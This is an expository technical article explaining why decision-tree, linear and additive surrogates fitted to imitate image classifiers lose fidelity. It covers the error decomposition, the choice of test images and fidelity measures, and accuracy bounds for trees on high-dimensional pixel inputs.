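# Why global surrogate explanations lose accuracy on high-dimensional image inputs

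## What a global surrogate is and where its error comes from

A global surrogate is a small, readable model fitted to imitate a larger model that is too complicated to read. The larger model might be a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes using millions of learned numbers. The surrogate might be a decision tree, which applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the input, or a linear formula, which computes a weighted sum of some of the inputs. Its purpose is to show how the network behaves in general. The imitation is often good when the input is a table row with a few dozen entries, but often poor when the input is an image. The usual explanation, the curse of dimensionality, accounts for only part of this error. The amount of data that learning can require grows very fast with the number of inputs, so some of the error shrinks as the surrogate's builder gathers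 more data, but some would remain even with unlimited data.

### The procedure and its origins

By convention, f is the model being explained and g is the surrogate. Researchers call f a black-box model when they rely only on submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. To build g for an image classifier, they collect a set of images, which need no human labels, and submit each one to f. Each submission is a query, and f's output becomes the image's label. A fitting algorithm then looks for a g that reproduces these labels. Researchers test g on images that weren't used in the fitting. If f and g pick the same class for 820 of 1,000 such images, they agree on 82%. Researchers then read g as an account of f, and how much they should trust that account depends heavily on the test result.

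Fidelity is how closely the surrogate g matches the model f, and it can be measured in several ways. It differs from accuracy, which compares a model's predictions with the truth. If f mistakes a husky for a wolf, a faithful surrogate makes the same mistake.

Global surrogates grew out of attempts in the 1990s to extract rules from neural networks. Many of the earlier techniques worked only for networks with a particular architecture or training method. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that needs only the network's outputs for chosen inputs. An ordinary tree algorithm divides its examples among the branches at every split, so it has few left for choosing the lowest splits. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path so far and queries the network on them. In the experiments, it considered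 at least 1,000 examples before each split. On four problems with 13 to 64 input features, the trees agreed with their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test examples. The networks were tiny by later standards, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, used the same idea but generated inputs deep in the tree more efficiently. In their largest benchmark, which had 384 features, the model being explained was a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that predicted patients' risk of diabetes. Neither paper's benchmarks included images.

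A surrogate g needs high fidelity to describe f's behaviour, but high fidelity does not prove that g works the way f does. A high score on unseen inputs establishes that their outputs match, and two models can reach the same outputs in different ways. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that models with nearly identical performance often rely on different features. Bastani and his co-authors therefore seem to go too far when they argue that a tree which approximates f well mirrors the computation that f performs.

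### Global and local surrogates

A local surrogate approximates f only near one input. To build one for an image, the builder generates variations of the image, runs f on them, and fits a simple model to the outputs, often giving more weight to the variations closest to the original. LIME, a widely used explanation method, works this way. Approximating f locally is easier than approximating it globally because a simple model can closely match a complicated function over a small region.

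Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe the choice as a trade-off between the surrogate's complexity, its fidelity, and its coverage (the size of the region over which it has to hold). In one of their toy experiments, they took a neural network with two input features and fitted linear surrogates to neighbourhoods of different sizes around a single point. As the neighbourhood grew, fidelity fell and the weight on one feature changed sign, from negative in the small neighbourhoods to positive in the largest. So a local surrogate can be correct about its own region and still mislead anyone who takes it as a summary of the whole model. Local surrogates also leave more work to the user, who has to check each prediction separately, as Bastani and colleagues point out.

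### What counts as readable

Poyiadzi and colleagues note that a deep decision tree, or a linear model with many non-zero weights, can be hard to interpret, even though both types of model are usually considered readable. A workable definition of "readable" therefore limits the model's size. Vidal and Ferry describe simplicity, meaning compact models with few features, as a widely used practical proxy for transparency. Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 tests, but noted that in some domains only a very large tree would describe the network faithfully. In a user study with 46 graduate students, Bastani and colleagues used a tree with 31 nodes, of which 15 were tests and the rest were end points.

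A limit of ten tree levels, or a few dozen weights, is generous by comparison. A full ten-level tree has 1,023 tests and 1,024 end points, or leaves. Hardly anyone would read all of it, though a patient reader can follow the ten tests that lead to any single answer. The exact limit is a matter of judgement, but it matters for the error that some limit exists and that the builder cannot remove it without defeating the surrogate's purpose.

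### How an image becomes a long list of numbers

A surrogate fitted directly to pixels receives each image as a list of numbers in a fixed order. The simplest standard case is *The MNIST Database* of handwritten digits, distributed by LeCun, Cortes and Burges. Each image has 28 rows of 28 pixels, with one grey level between 0 and 255 per pixel, which makes 784 values. Colour images need three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* gives the layout for colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. The file lists the 1,024 red values row by row, then the green, then the blue, for a total of 3,072. Entry 500 is the amount of red at row 16, column 20, whatever object is there. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the common format of 224 × 224 pixels in colour gives 150,528 values.

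The number of values is the input dimension, d. Dividing the range of each value into m equal parts splits the input space into m^d cells. With ten divisions, three values make 1,000 cells and six make a million. If f could behave in any way inside each cell, a learner would need at least one query per cell to know what f does there. Even the coarsest useful grid, which records only whether each value is high or low, has 2^d cells, and as d grows this number soon exceeds any possible supply of images.

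| Image set | One image | Values per image (d) | Cells with two divisions (2^d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | about 10^236 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | about 10^925 |
| ImageNet, common format | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | about 10^45,313 |

MNIST has 60,000 training images. Dividing each pixel's range into high and low gives 32,768 cells for 15 pixels and 65,536 for 16, so the images could fill every cell for at most 15 of the 784 pixels, even if they were spread out perfectly.

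The arithmetic is correct, but it describes a worst case. Photographs occupy very little of the grid; *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that 26 to 43 variables can describe how ImageNet images vary. More importantly, the grid count is the number of queries needed to learn an arbitrary function cell by cell, and a readable surrogate is not built that way. A ten-level tree divides image space into at most 1,024 regions, whether an image has 784 values or 150,528, and gives one answer for each region. Once the tests are in place, filling in those answers takes thousands or tens of thousands of queries. But if f's behaviour takes a million regions to describe, the tree is too small to fit it well, however many queries the builder makes. The grid count does not distinguish this problem from a shortage of data.

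### The error budget

If the surrogate g and the model f disagree on 30% of unseen images, comparing four surrogates within the same size limit helps show where that disagreement comes from. D(g) is the share of images on which g and f disagree, measured over the evaluation distribution, the population of images on which the surrogate has to perform.

- g₁ is the readable surrogate that agrees best with f on the evaluation distribution.
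- g₂ agrees best with f on the population that supplied the queries, which may be a different one.
- g₃ agrees best with f on the n queries that the builder actually made.
- g₄ is the surrogate that the fitting algorithm returned.

The disagreement of the finished surrogate is then

D(g₄) = D(g₁) + [D(g₂) − D(g₁)] + [D(g₃) − D(g₂)] + [D(g₄) − D(g₃)].

The equation is trivially true because the intermediate terms cancel, but each piece has its own cause. D(g₁) is the approximation error. The brackets that follow are, in order, the distribution mismatch, the estimation error and the search error. Suppose, for illustration, that the four surrogates disagree with f on 22%, 25%, 29% and 30% of images. Unlimited queries from the same source would remove the four percentage points of estimation error and, if nothing else changed, reduce the final disagreement to 26%. In practice, the builder has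 only g₄ and must infer the size of each piece.

Apart from the mismatch term, this decomposition comes from *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, in which Bottou and Bousquet added a term for imperfect optimisation to the older split between approximation and estimation. They measure error relative to the best possible predictor, which in ordinary learning still makes mistakes because the labels are noisy. A surrogate's labels come from f, which normally returns the same output each time for the same image. The best possible predictor would therefore always agree with f, so the terms, including mismatch, account for all of the surrogate's disagreement with f.

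*Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a recent review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the same three components but calls them approximation, statistical and optimization error. It measures optimization error on the training sample, and its components add up to an upper bound on the error instead of its exact value. In the exact version, a single term can be negative, for example when an imperfect search finds a surrogate that does better on new images than the best fit to the sample.

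Approximation error depends on the kind of surrogate and its task. It falls if the builder raises the surrogate's size limit, and it can fall if the surrogate receives inputs that make f's behaviour simpler to describe or has to approximate f over a narrower range of images. The definition of approximation error does not include the number of queries.

Estimation error is the part of a surrogate's error that depends directly on sample size. A small sample contains chance patterns, such as a corner pixel that happens to be bright in most of the pictures f calls "ship", and a surrogate fitted to the sample reproduces them. More queries weaken these patterns, while a larger family of candidate surrogates offers more ways to fit them. Bastani and colleagues measured one effect of this when they extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and compared them node by node. Corresponding nodes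 had the same test 52% of the time with 2,000 samples per split and 67% of the time with 20,000. Even with the larger sample, a third of the tests varied from run to run, so a test found in one tree may not appear in another.

In most of machine learning, extra data also lowers approximation error indirectly, because a larger sample makes it safe to use a larger model. Surrogates don't get this benefit because their size is limited. For example, a tree limited to ten levels so that people can read it can't grow deeper, even after ten million queries.

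Search error comes from the fitting algorithm. Finding the best tree or the best small set of pixels is a hard combinatorial problem. There are about 10^54 ways to choose 30 pixels out of 784, for example. Common tree algorithms are greedy, which means they pick the test that helps most at each step and never reconsider it. Suppose f outputs "yes" exactly when two particular pixels are both bright or both dark, and each pixel is bright half the time, independently of the other. A two-level tree can reproduce f perfectly. But neither pixel alone helps predict the output, so even with unlimited data, a greedy algorithm finds no first test that improves the tree. It stops immediately, and the resulting tree is wrong half the time.

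Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, their tree converges to the tree that the same greedy procedure would build from infinite data. The theorem does not establish how far that tree is from f, or from the best tree of its size. More data can also make the search harder. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) observes that it tends to increase the computation needed to reach the same optimisation accuracy. The remedy is a better algorithm or more computing time.

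Distribution mismatch depends on where the queries come from. Because f can label any input, a surrogate can be trained on artificial inputs once the real ones run out, and both tree-extraction methods do this. TREPAN supplements the real examples with artificial ones, drawing each feature separately from that feature's typical values, subject to the tests on the path. Bastani and colleagues use a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, within each of which the features also vary independently. Patient records generated this way may be only slightly unusual, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related, so drawing them separately produces something close to television static. The classifier still assigns the static to some class, and the surrogate learns those assignments. More queries of this kind bring the surrogate closer to g₂, the best imitator of f on static, which may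 be a bad imitator of f on photographs. Using real photographs avoids most of this problem, but their supply is limited, and they too may come from a different source than the images on which the surrogate has to perform.

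## Choosing the test images and the measure of fidelity

A fidelity score is an average over a population of images, so it can't be interpreted until the builder names that population. The same surrogate can match f on most images of one kind and on few of another. Builders can easily overlook this when they query f with artificial images, because the most convenient test inputs are then additional artificial images.

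### The evaluation distribution

A credit-scoring example shows how much fidelity can differ between two populations. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) took a neural network that predicts from 23 features whether a credit card client will default. They assumed that the real client records were confidential, so they generated 10,000 random records and fitted a decision tree to the network's predictions for them. The tree agreed with the network on 82.7% of the random records but on only 25.3% of real ones. Its first rule was that a client with a past payment above 373,000 will not default, whatever else is in the client's history. Only 6 of the 30,000 real clients had made such a payment, and the tree predicted default for all but 7 of the 30,000. Someone who saw only the 82.7% figure would have believed that the rule described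 how the network works.

Adding more random records did not help, because their distribution did not match that of the real data. This mismatch can be a problem even with few dimensions. In a toy problem with two input features, the trees that Marton and colleagues fitted to random queries agreed with the network on at most 36.2% of the real data.

With images, the gap between random and real inputs is much wider, because random pixels almost never form anything like a photograph. Ruderman (1994) noted that anyone can check this by generating random images on a computer. A surrogate's fidelity on such images measures how closely it matches f on inputs that f will almost never receive.

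Augmented images, such as photographs that have been cropped, rotated or recoloured, are much closer to real photographs. Research on knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network, gives some idea of how much closer. In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) trained students on ImageNet's thousand classes using only crops of a single picture, labelled by the teacher. The student's accuracy on real photographs was 0.1%, the level of chance, when the picture was random noise, and 52.2% after the same amount of training when it was a photograph of a city. With more training, the city photograph gave 66.2%, against the teacher's 69.5%. On the easier CIFAR-10, noise gave 69.3% and a picture of animals gave 93.3%. These results show that augmented crops carry useful information about f, but the students were large, flexible networks, and a ten-level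 tree might not be able to extract that information.

Images that are useful for training a surrogate can still be poor for testing it. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained students on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, with several kinds of augmentation. The heaviest kind combined rotation, flipping and colour changes, and a student trained this way agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 60% of the augmented training images. Yet on ordinary test images, it agreed with its teacher more often than some students trained with milder augmentation, even though those students had shown higher agreement on their own training images. Comparing these students on augmented images would therefore have ranked them wrongly. The same caution applies to images from a generative model and to the masked images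 that local explainers produce.

For most purposes, then, the test images should be real photographs from the source on which f will be used, and they should be new to both models. Images from f's own training set are atypical because f has already been fitted to them. Stanton and colleagues split a dataset in half and trained a teacher on one half. Students that learned from that same half matched the teacher less well on new images than students that learned from the other half. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, accepts an exception for studies of a model's behaviour on hypothetical inputs, for instance to test its robustness, but asks researchers to state this goal.

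### Three measures

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the test images, and let fⱼ(x) and gⱼ(x) be the probabilities that the two models give to class j. Top-1 agreement is the share of test images on which the models choose the same class:

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[argmaxⱼ fⱼ(xᵢ) = argmaxⱼ gⱼ(xᵢ)].

The bracket is 1 when the model and the surrogate give the same top class, and 0 otherwise. The share of disagreement, D(g) in the error budget, is one minus the fidelity.

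Variance explained, or R², applies to a single numerical output, such as the probability of "ship". With f̄ as the average of that output over the test images,

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)².

A perfect copy scores 1. A surrogate that always outputs f̄ scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

The average KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares all the class probabilities at once:

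KL = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ fⱼ(xᵢ) · ln[fⱼ(xᵢ) / gⱼ(xᵢ)].

It is 0 for a perfect copy and has no upper limit. Three invented images with two possible classes, "cat" and "dog", show how much the measures can differ for the same pair of models.

| f's probability of "cat" | g's probability of "cat" | Same class? | Squared difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | no | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
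| 0.99 | 0.51 | yes | 0.2304 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | yes | 0.0001 | infinite |

Top-1 agreement counts the near-tie in the first row as a disagreement and the second row as an agreement, even though f is almost certain there and g is close to 50/50. It is the natural choice when f returns only a class, or when its users act only on the class. Its main weakness is that a surrogate can score well without using the image at all. If f predicts "dog" on 90% of the test images, a surrogate that always predicts "dog" scores 90%.

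Accuracy alone also produces agreement. *More Accurate, Less Human* works out the case of two observers who are each right 95% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated: according to *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), they will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of items. Accuracy can cap agreement too. Stanton and colleagues point out that a model with 55% accuracy can agree with one of 95% on at most 60% of images, while a model with 75% accuracy must agree with it on at least 70%, even if nobody trained either to imitate it. (They control for this with a second student that learned from an unrelated teacher.)

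A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The surrogate that always answers "dog" has a chance agreement of 90% and a kappa of 0. If g instead answers "dog" on 90% of images, as f does, and agrees with f on 90%, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.44. Researchers who compare classifiers often compute kappa on whether each answer is correct instead of on the answers themselves. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that this version must be low whenever the two accuracies differ greatly, so it is poorly suited to comparing a small surrogate with a strong network.

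R² is useful when the size of f's output matters, but its denominator, the variance of that output, depends on the test images. Suppose the mean squared difference between f and g is 0.01. If f's output has a variance of 0.10 over a varied set of photographs, R² is 0.90. On a narrower set, where the variance is 0.02, the same error gives an R² of 0.50. This makes R² values from different image sets hard to compare. Even with a high R², g can assign many images a different class than f does if its small errors fall near f's decision threshold.

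KL divergence is useful when f's full set of probabilities carries information, for example that a husky looks somewhat like a wolf and nothing like a teapot. With trees, however, the average can become infinite. If f labelled every query that reached a leaf "cat", and the builder stores plain class frequencies there, g gives "dog" a probability of zero. Any later image in that leaf to which f gives even a slight chance of "dog" makes the average infinite, as in the table's last row. Builders avoid this by adding a small amount to every class, but the amount they choose can affect the score more than the tree does. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL, avoids this problem because it has an upper limit.

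The choice of measure also matters on real images. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compares ImageNet students with a larger teacher. A network trained without distillation disagreed with the teacher's top class on 26.4% of images, and the best distilled student disagreed on 23.5%, a modest gain. Between the same two networks, JS divergence fell from 0.260 to 0.106. A control student from random control distillation had an even lower divergence, 0.099, but disagreed on 27.4% of images, more than the network trained without distillation. Since the measures can rank surrogates in opposite orders, a builder should choose one before seeing the results, and reporting a second beside it takes little extra work.

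### Comparing with a reference, region by region

Burger proposes a score that makes the comparison with a trivial surrogate explicit. It starts from the mean squared difference between two models' probabilities over the evaluation distribution, written D(g,f). The builder then names a reference predictor r and computes

Target-Model Skill = 1 − D(g,f) / D(r,f).

A skill of 1 means that g reproduces f exactly, 0 means that it does no better than r, and a negative value means that it does worse. If r always outputs f's average over the test images, the skill is R². The more general form lets the builder choose a more demanding reference, such as a model that uses only an image's average colour. The same ratio works for shares of disagreement. If a surrogate agrees with f on 92% of the images and always answering "dog" agrees on 90%, the surrogate's skill is 1 − 8/10, or 0.2.

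Skill is still an average, so it can hide a region where the surrogate fails. Burger tested this with a neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. He chose 50 points where the network was almost undecided and fitted a simple logistic model around each, using 3,000 randomly displaced points. He then measured the error on 4,500 new points drawn the same way.

| Distance from the chosen point | Share of test points | Mean squared difference | Skill |
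|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The surrogates were least accurate near the points they were supposed to explain, where their error was about twice the overall figure. The overall figure barely reflects this because it weights each region by its share of the test points, and few test points were that close. These were local surrogates on two-dimensional data, so the numbers do not carry over to global surrogates of image classifiers, but any average over test images is weighted in the same way. If 2% of the test photographs are ambulances and g disagrees with the classifier on all of them, its agreement drops by only two percentage points.

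Builders can look for such failures by reporting fidelity separately for each class, each source of images, and images on which f has low confidence. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable, since a single simple model may smooth over different kinds of behaviour.

### What a faithful surrogate can miss

People often want to explain a network because it outperforms simpler models, but a surrogate can score well on fidelity and still leave out whatever makes the network better. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured fidelity with a linearity score, the R² between a network's output and the best linear imitation of it. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92. Against the actual costs, however, the network had an R² of 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the data had 0.78, and the surrogate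 had only 0.67. The network's advantage over a linear model lay in the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate did not reproduce.

There is probably a second reason the surrogate did worse than the other linear model. If both were fitted by least squares to the same inputs, they would differ only if the network's errors followed a linear trend, and a faithful surrogate copies those errors. The result comes from one small tabular dataset, and it does not make 0.92 a wrong measure of fidelity. But it suggests that anyone with true labels could also train a model of the same kind and size directly on those labels and check whether the surrogate predicts them any better. If it does not, the surrogate's rules are a doubtful guide to why the network performs well.

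Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using the middle 80% of the income range. The linearity score varied with the test population. It was about 0.65 in that range and in the top tenth of incomes, but 0.289 in the bottom tenth. Another network learned the curve x·sin(x) between −4 and 4 almost perfectly, but its linear surrogate scored −0.01. The curve is symmetrical about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. The surrogate therefore captured none of the curve's variation, even though there is no curse of dimensionality with a single input.

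### How many test images are enough

Learning what f does across image space may take a vast number of queries, but measuring how often a finished surrogate agrees with f does not. Each test image, whatever its size, contributes a single 1 or 0, and the builder only has to estimate how common the 1s are. This is the same task as estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. If A is the true agreement over the evaluation distribution and Â is the agreement on n test images, Hoeffding's inequality states that

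P(|Â − A| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives a 95% margin of √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 3.0 percentage points for 2,000 images and 1.4 for 10,000. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, derives the one-sided version, √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where δ is the accepted chance of error. Neither formula contains the input dimension, so the margins are the same for MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs.

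The inequality allows for the widest possible spread of scores. If agreement is near 90%, the usual normal approximation gives a narrower margin of about 1.3 points with 2,000 images. Margins are wider for small regions because only the images inside them count. A region with 4.3% of 2,000 test images contains 86 images and has a Hoeffding margin of almost 15 points. The bound also applies to the mean squared difference between probabilities, which always lies between 0 and 1, but not to KL divergence, which a single image can make arbitrarily large.

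The guarantee requires independent draws from the evaluation distribution, and ten crops of one photograph or ten frames of one video are not independent. If 2,000 test images consist of ten near-identical crops from each of 200 photographs, the margin could be close to 10 points instead of 3. The guarantee also covers only the population that supplied the images, so a test on 10,000 newly generated arrays of static gives a precise estimate of fidelity on static, but not on photographs.

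The builder must also finalize the surrogate before looking at the test results. Comparing several surrogates is fairly harmless if all were finalized in advance. For 100 candidates and 2,000 images, dividing the 5% chance of error equally among the candidates widens the margin of error from 3.0 to 4.6 points. But if the builder adjusts a surrogate in response to its score and tests it again on the same images, the surrogate depends on the test set, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly (Allouah and Duchi, 2026, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*).

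Ordinary reuse of test data has often done little damage. Allouah and Duchi cite a survey of more than a hundred machine learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting to the test data. But their own deliberate attacks on language model benchmarks inflated scores more when the feedback covered several criteria. The gap between reused and fresh test data then reached an average of 8.4 points in the worst tenth of trials, against 4.1 when the feedback was a single score. A builder who tunes a surrogate against separate scores for each class is also using detailed feedback, though without trying to exploit it. It is safer to tune on one set of photographs and report fidelity on another, which takes little extra work because f supplies the labels.

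## Choosing a readable surrogate and finding its accuracy limit

Keeping a surrogate small enough to read limits how closely it can match f, and the limit depends on the kind of surrogate. With few inputs, the loss of accuracy can be small. In a toy problem with two input features, Poyiadzi and colleagues labelled a dense grid of points across the whole input range, so a shortage of samples hardly mattered. A tree with only seven leaves matched the black-box model on 92% of those points. With hundreds of inputs, a much larger tree can be barely better than a constant guess on a function that a linear formula reproduces exactly, though linear formulas fail on other functions.

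### Trees and spread-out dependence

Trees do worst when f depends a little on every pixel. Suppose an image has d pixels, each of which is +1 (light) or −1 (dark) with equal probability, independently of the others, and let

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d) / √d.

This f measures overall brightness. The d pixels are independent and each has a variance of 1, so their sum has a variance of d, and dividing it by √d gives f a variance of 1.

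A tree of depth k outputs one number per leaf, and the best number for each leaf is the average of f over the images that reach it. The tree's accuracy limit follows in four steps.

1. A path from the root to a leaf has at most k tests, so it fixes the values of at most k pixels.
2. The choice of each test depends only on the pixels already checked. Because the pixels are independent, the results say nothing about the other d − k pixels, each of which still has mean 0 and variance 1.
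3. Within a leaf, f therefore varies only through the unchecked pixels, and its variance there is at least (d − k)/d.
4. That variance is the tree's mean squared error. Since f has a total variance of 1, R² is at most 1 − (d − k)/d = k/d.

A ten-level tree thus explains at most 1.3% of the variance when d = 784, and 0.007% when d = 150,528. This limit does not depend on the number of queries. To explain 90% at d = 784, the tree would need 706 levels and, if every path had that length, about 10^212 leaves. Letting paths vary in length does not help much, because the average path in a tree with N leaves contains at most log₂ N informative tests. A tree with a million leaves would explain at most about 2.5% when d = 784.

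A linear surrogate with 784 equal weights reproduces this f exactly and can be described as "overall brightness", but one restricted to 30 pixels explains only 30/784, or 3.8%, of its variance. The full surrogate needs every pixel and is readable only because its weights follow a simple pattern. Trees also learn such functions inefficiently from finite samples. In *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021) prove that a large class of tree algorithms does much worse than the best achievable rate on sums of single-feature functions.

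The result is similar if f outputs only a class. For example, if f outputs "light" when most pixels are light and "dark" otherwise, the best ten-level tree agrees with it on about 53.5% of images at d = 784 and 50.3% at d = 150,528. A surrogate that always outputs the same class agrees on 50%.

A more general limit follows from an argument by O'Donnell, Saks and colleagues (2005), in *Every decision tree has an influential variable*. The influence of a pixel is the probability that flipping it, and nothing else, changes f's answer. Let I be the largest influence of any pixel and M the share of images that receive f's more common answer. For any yes-or-no f on independent ±1 pixels, each equally likely to be light or dark, a tree of depth k satisfies

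agreement ≤ M + k·I/2.

To see why, suppose we run the tree on a random image x and draw a second, independent image y. We then make a hybrid that has x's values at the pixels the tree checked and y's values everywhere else. The tree gives the hybrid the same answer as x. The hybrid is distributed like any other image, so f agrees with the tree on it at the usual rate. Next, we replace the checked pixels with y's values one by one, in the order the tree checked them. Each replacement changes the pixel half the time, so it changes f's answer with probability at most I/2. After at most k replacements, the image is y, which is independent of the tree's answer on x, so f's answer on y matches that answer with probability at most M.

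For the "mostly light" classifier with 784 pixels, I is about 2.9% and the bound is 64%. This is well above the true limit of 53.5%, but computing the bound requires no knowledge of f beyond M and I. *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (2021) derives an inequality of the same form by pruning tests on variables with little influence.

A tree can fail even when pixels have high influence. If f outputs whether the number of light pixels is even, flipping any pixel changes the output. Yet no tree with fewer than d levels is more accurate than random guessing, because both outputs remain equally likely if even one pixel is unchecked.

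### Correlated and duplicated pixels

Pixels in photographs are far from independent, and this can help a tree enormously. Suppose that every pair of pixels has the same correlation ρ and that f is again overall brightness, now written as the average of all d pixels (rescaling does not affect R²). The average of m such pixels has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/m. By symmetry, the best linear prediction from k pixels uses their average, and its R² is the squared correlation between that average and f. Every pixel has the same covariance with f, so the covariance between the two averages equals the variance of f. The expression then simplifies to

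R² = (ρ + (1 − ρ)/d) / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With k = 10, the formula gives the following values.

| Correlation between pixels (ρ) | R² at d = 784 | R² at d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 0.007% |
| 0.01 | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| 0.1 | 53.2% | 52.6% |
| 0.3 | 81.3% | 81.1% |

At a correlation of 0.3, using almost 200 times as many pixels hardly changes the result. The pixels largely vary together, so ten of them are enough to estimate the average well.

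If the pixel values jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the formula gives an upper limit for any predictor that uses k pixels, including nonlinear ones. A ten-level tree falls somewhat short of 81% because each test records only whether a pixel is above a threshold. But a tree that tests whether each of ten pixels is brighter than average still explains about 70%.

With two-valued pixels, the formula limits only linear predictors. Suppose a lamp is on in half of the images, and each pixel independently matches the lamp's state, light or dark, 77.4% of the time. The correlation between pixels is again 0.3. Ten pixels usually reveal whether the lamp is on, and a ten-level tree that uses them optimally explains about 91% of the variance in the lamp's state.

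Duplicating pixels shows even more clearly that the tree's accuracy depends on the number of independent values in an image rather than its pixel count. Suppose a 28 × 28 image with independent pixels is enlarged by copying each pixel into a 14 × 14 block. The new image has 153,664 pixels, but a ten-level tree still explains 1.3% of the variation in overall brightness. If all the new pixels were independent, it would explain 0.0065%. Similarly, if a 224 × 224 image consists of 16 uniform, independent blocks, the tree explains 10/16, or 62.5%, of the variation.

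A higher pixel count therefore does not by itself make a tree less accurate. If f depends on a single pixel, one test reproduces it at any resolution. A shallow tree fails on overall brightness when f depends on many pixels and those pixels carry separate information. Real photographs fall between the independent and duplicated cases, and a classifier may rely on fine details that neighbouring pixels do not share, so we cannot tell from pixel correlation alone how well a tree will do.

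### Linear and additive surrogates

An additive surrogate is more flexible than a linear one because it adds up one curve per pixel. It can therefore represent an output that rises and then falls as a pixel gets brighter. It would reproduce the curve x·sin(x), which Eshbaugh's straight-line surrogate did not explain at all. But neither type can represent an interaction, in which the effect of one pixel depends on the value of another.

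If the pixels are independent, the variance of f divides neatly into these parts. Write

f(x) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Here f₀ is the average output. The single-pixel effect fᵢ(xᵢ) is the average output for a given value of pixel i, minus f₀. The interaction fᵢⱼ is the average output for given values of both pixels, minus f₀ and their two single-pixel effects, and the higher terms follow the same pattern. Each term averages to zero over any one of its pixels, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add:

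Var(f) = Σᵢ Vᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Vᵢⱼ + …

The best additive surrogate keeps f₀ and all the single-pixel effects, and its R² is Σᵢ Vᵢ / Var(f). For example, if f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with independent ±1 pixels, each of the three terms has a variance of 1, so no additive surrogate can explain more than two thirds of the variance. A linear surrogate also misses any curvature in the single-pixel effects, although the effect of a pixel with only two values is always linear.

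Varying whether a shape is light on dark or dark on light can remove single-pixel effects entirely. Suppose f outputs +1 for a cross and −1 for a ring, the two shapes are equally common, and each is equally often light on a dark background and dark on a light one. Every pixel is then light in half of the crosses and half of the rings, including the centre pixel, which belongs to the shape in a cross and to the background in a ring. So f averages 0 whatever the value of any single pixel, which makes it uncorrelated with every function of one pixel and with every sum of such functions. The best additive surrogate is therefore a constant with an R² of 0, however many queries the builder makes. This argument does not require the pixels to be independent.

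A two-level tree reproduces the same f exactly. It checks a corner pixel to find the background colour and then checks the centre pixel. If the two pixels differ, the shape is a cross. But a greedy algorithm would not find this tree, as in the earlier example of two matching pixels.

Here too, the limit depends on how accuracy is measured. A surrogate that applies a threshold to a linear score can reach 75% agreement, for instance by classifying all crosses and half of the rings correctly. It can't do better, because the scores of an image and its negative average to the formula's constant term. If that term is positive, the surrogate misclassifies at least one image in every such pair of rings, and if it is negative, at least one in every pair of crosses. Ordinary least-squares fitting would not find even the 75% solution, because it gives every image the same score.

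Adding products of pixel pairs to the formula would solve the problem, but 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs and 150,528 form about 11 billion. The surrogate stays readable only if a few pairs are enough.

Experiments with additive surrogates on tabular data show the same limit. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) fitted additive models to the outputs of neural networks. They describe the surrogate as the best additive approximation of the network, which leaves out a "pure-interaction residual". On a bicycle-rental dataset with 12 features, they built one surrogate with splines (smooth piecewise polynomials) and another with boosted trees. Both differed from the network by a root mean squared error of 0.92. The later version, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, reports that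 the network's own error on the true labels was only 0.38. Since two very different, flexible fitting methods reached the same error, most of the 0.92 probably comes from the additive form and not from a shortage of data.

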